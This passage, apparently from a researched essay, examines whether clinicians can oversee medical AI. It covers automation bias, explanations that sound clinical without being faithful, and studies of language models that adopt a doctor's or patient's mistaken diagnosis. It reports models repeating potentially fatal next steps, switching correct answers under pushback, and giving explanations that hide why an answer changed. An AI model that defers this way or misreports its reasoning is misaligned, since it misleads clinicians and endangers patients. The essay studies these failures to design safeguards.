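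The method revealed more when the models used a survey of technology workers to predict who had sought mental health treatment. US citizenship was the most influential feature for two of the three models. A clinician could reasonably object to the use of citizenship, and might never have learned of it from an explanation written to sound clinical.

### Plausible, faithful and useful

An explanation is plausible if it looks like clinical reasoning, faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and useful if it helps the reviewer catch errors. It can be plausible without being faithful or useful.

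Suppose a model detects chest drains and reports a collapsed lung whenever it finds one. Of 100 patients with drains, 80 still have a collapsed lung and 20 have recovered, so the model is wrong about 20. A separate language model then writes a reason for each report: "Lung edge visible, with no lung markings beyond it." This reason is plausible, since a radiologist might write it, but it isn't faithful, because erasing the drain from the image would change the model's answer and erasing the lung edge would not.

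The explanation isn't useful either, because the same sentence accompanies the 80 correct reports and the 20 wrong ones. A reviewer who reads it should still put the chance of a collapsed lung at 80%. If the confident wording raises that estimate to 95%, the reviewer will probably catch fewer of the 20 errors than with no explanation.

The message "drain detected" would look much less like clinical reasoning, but it would be faithful and give the radiologist a good reason to examine the lung. A faithful explanation can also be useless, such as a heat map that covers both the drain and the lung edge.

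Clinicians' approval of an explanation is weak evidence that it makes them better at checking the model. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations in dermatologists' own terms increased their trust in the system and their confidence in their diagnoses, compared with AI that gave no such explanations, but more trust is good only when the model is right. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), also reports better accuracy, which is more relevant to whether explanations are useful. To measure that usefulness, researchers still need to look separately at the cases where the AI is wrong.

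### Explanations in skin diagnosis

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with both lay people and doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures here are from the preprint.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 moles were melanoma or harmless, with and without an AI that was right about 10 of them. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence. One randomly assigned group saw nothing else, while the other groups also saw either a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI. The table gives the change in percentage points for each group.

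| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy was higher with written explanations because the AI was usually right, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, written explanations did significantly more harm than predictions alone (p = 0.035). If the AI had been right only half the time and people had responded in the same way, written explanations would have lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and predictions alone would have lowered it by 3.0.

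GPT-4V wrote justifications for another model's predictions, much like the language model in the chest drain example. Xu and colleagues found that it rarely invented signs, but applied real dermatological criteria to features that were unclear or only partly present. When the other model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V cited the different shapes of the mole's two halves, a standard warning sign.

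In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin condition in each photograph. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, and using it raised the physicians' accuracy by 21.5 points. The prediction alone helped most (25.8 points) and written explanations helped least (17.7 points), although this difference could be due to chance.

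Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors, because their accuracy hardly changed when it was wrong. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training, so "a bad explanation gets caught".

The data don't really show this, because physicians who were right about one case in nine had very little accuracy to lose. A physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to another at the AI's suggestion scores zero both times. The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. It classes people as deferential if they got wrong every case that the AI got wrong, but someone who knew little dermatology would usually get those cases wrong without any AI.

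One benefit for the physicians was clearer. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. This helps because a reviewer who knows when they are unsure can at least ask someone else.

Other research suggests that expertise may not help doctors catch errors. Digital Health Insights describes experiments in which doctors did not notice that a treatment was completely ineffective. They also appeared no better at spotting an AI's classification errors than lay people had been in an earlier study.

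### When experts follow wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image is. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

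Readers at every level of experience were less accurate when the suggestions were wrong, but the drop was smallest for the most experienced. The share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones and include no baseline without advice, so part of the gap may come from the help that right suggestions gave. The 30% error rate was also high, but a lower one might have made the radiologists less careful.

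By contrast, the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave the AI too little weight. They saw probabilities, whereas the mammography readers saw a specific category after ten correct suggestions. How much clinicians defer seems to depend a good deal on how the advice is presented and how well they have seen the system perform.

Explanations do not reliably solve the problem for clinicians either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with model predictions. Some of the models were deliberately biased, including one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The biased models made the clinicians less accurate, and adding image explanations did not significantly reduce the harm, although the highlighted regions could have revealed that the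 model was using irrelevant features.

Training in AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that tested the effect of wrong advice from a language model. The newsletter AI-Rx gives figures that appear to come from the same trial. Physicians who received advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%, while those who received error-free advice scored 84.9%, although all of them could ignore the advice. Like the mammography figures, these compare bad advice with good advice, so they don't show how the physicians would have scored without any.

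### The case against relying on review

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) argues that clinician review is a flawed safeguard that shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. It describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's answer could lead to unnecessary care. Overriding it means documenting the reasons and reassuring the patient, and the endocrinologist may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI is right.

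A clinician who is fairly sure that the AI is wrong may therefore still order a biopsy, and no explanation, however clear, would change that incentive.

Toro-Tobon is criticizing official guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization, which all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. According to the compliance guide *The EU AI Act*, European law requires hospitals to appoint qualified people to oversee each high-risk system. The guide recommends "explainability dashboards" to counter automation bias, but the skin experiment suggests that some explanations could make that bias worse. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 policy from the US federation of state medical boards that holds physicians accountable for harm from AI while acknowledging that they may be unable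 to explain its recommendations.

Review is also harder when the model is good. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI is rarely wrong. Suppose a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches half of those errors. A better model is wrong on only 10, but the reviewer, who now rarely sees an error, catches just 2. Patients are safer, since 8 errors get through instead of 25, but the reviewer contributes much less.

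In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when a system fails. Forty-eight participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate, but set its accuracy to 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

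Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Only 6 of the 48 reported noticing the decline unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes in the system. In the group that also classified each recording without the AI, unaided accuracy did not decline significantly, but confidence did. The researchers tentatively suggest that these participants doubted themselves more than they doubted the AI.

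Review still did some good here, because the AI was wrong every time and the people working with it were right more than half the time. But they would have done better without it. On the first ten recordings, when the AI worked well, their review made its results worse.

According to an article summarized in Duke Health's *Comment*, clinicians who oversee an AI system need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. Familiar reasoning could help with the knowledge and perhaps save some time, but it doesn't give clinicians more authority. HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026) summarizes a harsher article by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who consider most such oversight symbolic.

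The legal scholar Nicholson Price would rely less on clinicians. He proposes that regulators have developers test how their systems perform with minimal clinician oversight, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He hopes such systems could eventually work in places with little medical expertise. The tests would be valuable even where a clinician reviews every case, because they would show how much safety depends on that review.

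### Designs that support the clinician's reasoning

Toro-Tobon's criticism applies most directly to systems that present a verdict and ask for approval. Designers have tried to get clinicians to think more independently, most simply by having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Zewe's article recommends this and suggests that the AI then point out other conditions to consider. In the skin study, seeing the AI first made participants more likely to count as deferential, by 19 percentage points among physicians with written explanations. But the order did not significantly affect final accuracy in either experiment.

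Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help participants with the heart recordings either. On the last ten, those who answered first gave the right final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had also mismatched the sound and the picture for these recordings, which may have affected the result, but writing down an answer evidently doesn't make people stick to it.

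If clinicians record an initial answer before seeing the AI's, the hospital can also compare it with their final answer and count how often the AI led them to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a more elaborate design in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case separately from the clinician, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and criticize each diagnosis. Seventy physicians worked through written cases and scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they saw the AI's analysis after giving their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points.

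An earlier trial with the same cases and an unmodified language model found no significant benefit, so the structure may have helped. But these were separate trials, and the AI alone averaged 87%, so following it was usually a good strategy. Everett and colleagues did not insert errors to test whether comparing the AI's analysis with their own helped physicians find them. In the group that answered first, the AI's input raised scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases and lowered them in 12. The AI's analysis was also less independent in that group because it often overlapped with what the physician had entered.

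A system could also offer evidence and leave the verdict to the clinician. For the faint shadow in the earlier example, it might show the patient's old X-rays and similar shadows from other patients, along with those patients' CT results. The clinician would have to weigh the evidence because there would be no verdict to defer to. None of these trials tested a system that withheld its verdict.

In the skin study, the group that saw similar images came closest, but those images accompanied a prediction and all shared its diagnosis. When the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, people saw the mole beside confirmed melanomas, which made the wrong answer look well supported. A fairer display would show the most similar images whatever their diagnosis, which might be six melanomas and four harmless moles. Similarity would still depend on the model, which might match moles by the pen marks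 beside them, but a dermatologist would have a good chance of noticing pen marks in all ten photographs.

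## What happens when a language model adopts the reasoning of the doctor it advises?

A language model can come to resemble a clinician without any training on that clinician's records. Each piece of its answer depends on everything already in the conversation, so if a doctor types in a tentative diagnosis along with the case, the answer will depend partly on that diagnosis. A chatbot can adopt Dr Lund's opinion about one patient from a single sentence, whereas a developer would need hundreds of cases to estimate her accuracy.

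In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) define content steering as a model adopting diagnoses or plans that a clinician has just stated, beyond those it would have produced alone. The comparison with what the model would have produced alone matters because a good doctor and a good model will often agree anyway.

Suppose Reader D tells a model he thinks the faint shadow in the earlier example is a vessel crossing a rib, then asks for its opinion, and the model puts "vessel" first. If it would have done so without hearing his view, D has a real second opinion, but if it would otherwise have put "nodule" first, he has steered it. He can't tell which happened, because he sees only one answer.

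Open agreement, which researchers call sycophancy, is easier to notice than content steering. If the model first answers "nodule" and then says D is right when he objects, D can see that the answer changed. Content steering looks like independent support, so D may count his own opinion twice.

### Sixty-one published cases

Lopez and colleagues measured steering with 61 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between January 2024 and January 2026. They cut each case off before the doctors' discussion and gave it to eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each configuration answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions.

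In the first condition, the model saw only the case. In the second, it also saw expert input, which included appropriate next steps and the possible diagnoses from the published discussion, with the right one among them. In the third, it saw misleading input, which the researchers made by removing the right diagnosis from the expert's list and replacing the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest. The researchers told the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

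The models' answers still moved towards the clinician's. In the median configuration, the share of answers containing at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5% after expert input. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

Expert input raised the rate at which the models included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. The gain was significant in all 21 configurations and ranged from 9.2 to 44.2 points. Misleading input lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was significant in 14 configurations. GPT-4o's rate fell the most, by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning was essentially unaffected.

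The gain is hard to interpret because the expert's list always contained the right diagnosis. A model that scored 75% alone could therefore gain 25 points by ignoring the patient and copying the list. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this copying from better reasoning.

The models also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often after expert input. Copying the expert's list explains this less well, unless the expert also ranked that diagnosis first. But recognizing a diagnosis in a list is easier than producing it unprompted. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models averaged 76.9% on 1,035 diagnostic cases when they could choose from a set of answers, and 57.0% when they could not.

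The average loss of 5.4 points may also understate the danger. The misleading list left out the right diagnosis but included no argument for a particular wrong one, whereas a mistaken doctor often argues for one. The models could give only three to seven diagnoses, so they may have left out the right one partly because the doctor's suggestions took up the space.

The small loss could matter more to patients than the large gain. Suppose a doctor thinks of the right diagnosis for 700 of 1,000 patients, and a model working alone includes it 75% of the time, whether or not the doctor has thought of it. For the 700, steering improves the model's list only by adding a diagnosis the doctor already had, though this might stop the doctor from abandoning it. The model is most useful for the other 300. Working alone, it would suggest the right diagnosis for 225 of them. Steering would reduce that to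 209 with the average loss, and to 136 with a loss as large as GPT-4o's.

### Harmful recommendations

Clinicians rated the harm that each misleading next step could cause on a World Health Organization scale from none to death. The researchers analysed the 246 steps that could cause some harm, and the table shows the share of these that the models repeated.

| Potential harm | All models, in at least one of 20 answers | All models, in more than half of answers | GPT-4o, in at least one answer | Gemini 3 Pro (high reasoning), in at least one answer |
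|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% | 87.9% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% | 90.2% | 31.1% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Most configurations repeated a smaller share of the recommendations as the potential harm increased. Judging from the percentages, only 27 recommendations were in the most dangerous group. GPT-4o repeated 21 of these at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 3.

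Some of these repeats were probably not caused by the clinician's input, because a model might have suggested the same step without seeing it. This could account for nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's repeats, since misleading input raised its average overlap with the harmful steps by at most about half a percentage point, compared with 34.2 points for GPT-4o.

### Filtering, warnings and more reasoning

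One remedy is to ask the same question many times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. This filter cut the average share of potentially fatal recommendations that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%, and ten of the 21 configurations let none through. It also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that the expert suggested.

These figures overstate the filter's benefit to a doctor who would otherwise ask once, because they compare the filter with everything that appeared at least once in 20 answers. Suppose a model includes a harmful step in 10% of its answers. The filter would almost certainly remove it. The step has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 answers, but a doctor who asks once has only a 10% chance of seeing it.

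However, if the model repeats the step in 70% of its answers, the filter will let it through about 95% of the time, so the doctor would be better off asking once. Like a majority vote among clinicians, the filter removes occasional mistakes but not frequent ones. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 still repeated about three in ten of the potentially fatal recommendations in most of their answers.

A simpler remedy is to tell the model that the clinician may be wrong. Lopez and colleagues tried prefacing the clinician's input with a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning, telling the model that the user was inexperienced and prone to errors, and combining the two. They tested these warnings on GPT-5 without extra reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

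Misleading input had reduced how often GPT-5 included the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and all three warnings reversed the drop. With a warning, the share of moderately harmful steps repeated in most answers fell from 24.2% to 1.2% across the three models. The warnings were less reliable for potentially fatal steps. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of these at least once without a warning, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one.

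In practice, a doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis may feel sure of it and give the model no warning. Software could add the warning every time, since the models kept their gains from expert input even when it was included. But if much of that gain came from copying, the models must have kept copying useful diagnoses after the warning. The warning may have done more to stop them from dropping their own ideas than to make them independent.

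More reasoning before the answer helped some models. GPT-5's loss from misleading input shrank from 10.4 points without reasoning to between 1.7 and 4.4 points at the higher settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no consistent pattern.

### When the doctor argues back

Lopez and colleagues also tested open disagreement. After a model had chosen a diagnosis, a simulated doctor argued for the right one if the model was wrong, or for a plausible wrong one if the model was right. GPT-4o switched to the doctor's diagnosis 100% of the time when the doctor was right and 97% when the doctor was wrong. GPT-5 without reasoning switched 86% of the time when the doctor was right and 46% when the doctor was wrong. With more reasoning, those rates fell to 26% and 6%.

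These rates determine how much a doctor can learn when a model switches to the doctor's answer. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree, one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be. If GPT-4o then switches, the probability that the doctor is right rises only to 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.97), or 51%. If GPT-5 switches, it rises to 65% without reasoning and 81% with more reasoning. Agreement from a model that switches less readily is therefore stronger evidence that the doctor is right, but such a model also keeps most of its own mistakes when the doctor tries to correct them.

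Whether a doctor's explanation made a wrong diagnosis more persuasive depended on the model. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis 46% of the time when the doctor explained the alternative and 17% when the doctor merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct diagnosis less often when the doctor gave reasons (43%) than when the doctor gave none (74%). The researchers suggest that Claude may examine an explicit argument more critically, but they did not test this. Because the models differ, a hospital can't assume that a safeguard designed for one model will suit its replacement.

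### Does the source matter?

GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, which had some of the worst results, both date from 2024. Newer models, including later versions of Claude and GPT, may respond differently. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested four Claude models, including Claude Opus 5, in a small pilot audit.

Each model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. It then received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool it could call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist, and answered again. The table shows how many of its initially correct answers became wrong.

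| Model | False finding from a tool | False finding from a "radiologist" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Claude Sonnet 5 didn't call the tool in 7 of its 15 cases, so it never received the false finding in those. Claude Opus 5 gave the same answer to 16 of 18 questions whether the tool was right or wrong, which suggests that it mostly ignored the tool. These results therefore don't establish that the newer models trust radiologists and have learned to spot faulty tools.

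The radiologist's finding also arrived unrequested as ordinary text, while the tool's came as structured data in response to a call. Roy and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to the source and delivery method together. They stopped before reaching the planned 251 cases, so the exact rates are very uncertain.

The models' explanations would have been little help to a reviewer. When an answer became wrong, the explanation almost never mentioned a conflict with the false finding and usually cited the image as the basis for the answer. In one case, Claude Opus 5 first wrote that the diaphragm had its normal domed shape. After reading the radiologist's supposed finding, it agreed and reported that the dome was gone. A doctor who saw only the second explanation would have had no reason to think the model had ever read the image differently.

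Fang and colleagues tested the effect of the source more directly. After GPT-5-mini had diagnosed a case, they suggested a wrong diagnosis, keeping the wording the same and changing only who had supposedly proposed it. The model's final accuracy was 64.9% when the suggestion was attributed to experienced clinicians and 71.8% when it was attributed to medically untrained neighbours. In their main experiment, where the wording also differed, all seven models were 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points less accurate after the clinicians' suggestion.

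Models built for medicine were no safer than general ones. On one set of exam cases, the gap between the influence of a clinician's opinion and that of a neighbour's was 20 to 38 points for the four medical models and 5 to 15 points for the three general ones. A clinician's opinion reasonably deserves more weight than a neighbour's, but these models often let it replace a correct diagnosis when no new finding supported the change.

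Outside opinions can also help. When the prompt described how five clinicians voted, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 62.4% if one of them supported the right diagnosis to 90.0% if four did. With three in support, accuracy was 83.2%, almost the same as when the prompt named both diagnoses without any votes (82.9%). Much of the benefit may therefore have come from including the right diagnosis in the prompt.

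Patients can steer models too. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, adopted a patient's mistaken belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations.

### Who should answer first?

The simplest way to prevent content steering is to get the model's answer before it sees the clinician's. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that conform easily. In a sample from the randomized trial by Everett and colleagues, when the clinician answered first, GPT-4's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When GPT-4 went first, its list matched all three diagnoses from a comparable clinician 3% of the time. The sample was small, with 58 encounters from two cases, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

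Clinicians who saw the AI's answer first also scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, although their overall scores were not significantly different. The AI's greater independence may have helped them, or they may just have followed a model that did well alone, which is risky when the model is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who were initially right resisted a model's wrong advice only about 65% of the time.

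In the trial, only the first answer was independent, whether it came from the clinician or the AI. Software could keep both answers independent by having the clinician record an answer, sending the model only the case, and then showing the two answers together. This would take the clinician no longer than answering first does now.

A model can still lose its independence once the discussion starts. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models with false claims in 1.2 million trials based on 500 medical questions. The models adopted the claim in 2.5% of trials when it came with the question and in 7.0% when it came after a correct answer. In the second situation, the rate was 9.0% if the user claimed to be a physician and 5.1% if the user was a layperson.

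This is a reason for caution about letting the model answer first, but not a strong argument against it. The two main rates measure different things, since the second counts only reversals of a correct answer, and an earlier study that Ping and colleagues cite found the opposite pattern. If the software keeps the first answer on the screen, the doctor can also see that the model changed its answer from "nodule" after an objection that offered no new evidence.

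A more serious drawback of letting the model go first is that it may lack useful information the doctor has, such as that the patient's abdomen is rigid, that a previous scan excluded a clot, or that the patient looks much worse than yesterday. The doctor can share these facts without sharing a conclusion, for example by entering "new heart murmur and fever" but leaving out "I suspect an infected valve".

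This separation is never complete, because a doctor's conclusion affects which facts they collect. In the earlier acid reflux example, a model that saw only the facts the doctor had recorded could also suggest reflux without being told the diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the model a full case that someone else had written, as did Everett and colleagues.

Sometimes a clinician's suspicion is itself useful information. The neonatal nurses whom Sokol and colleagues describe recognized dangerous infections before they could explain how. A nurse who gave a model only the facts she could put into words would have left out her suspicion, which was her best evidence.

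A hospital could run the model twice in separate conversations, once with the facts alone and once with the clinician's suspicion added, and show both answers. If the clinician suspected infection and only the second answer mentioned it, she would know that the model was repeating her concern, not confirming it. She might still be right, and could order a test. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the software would need to run each version several times before attributing a difference to the clinician's suspicion.
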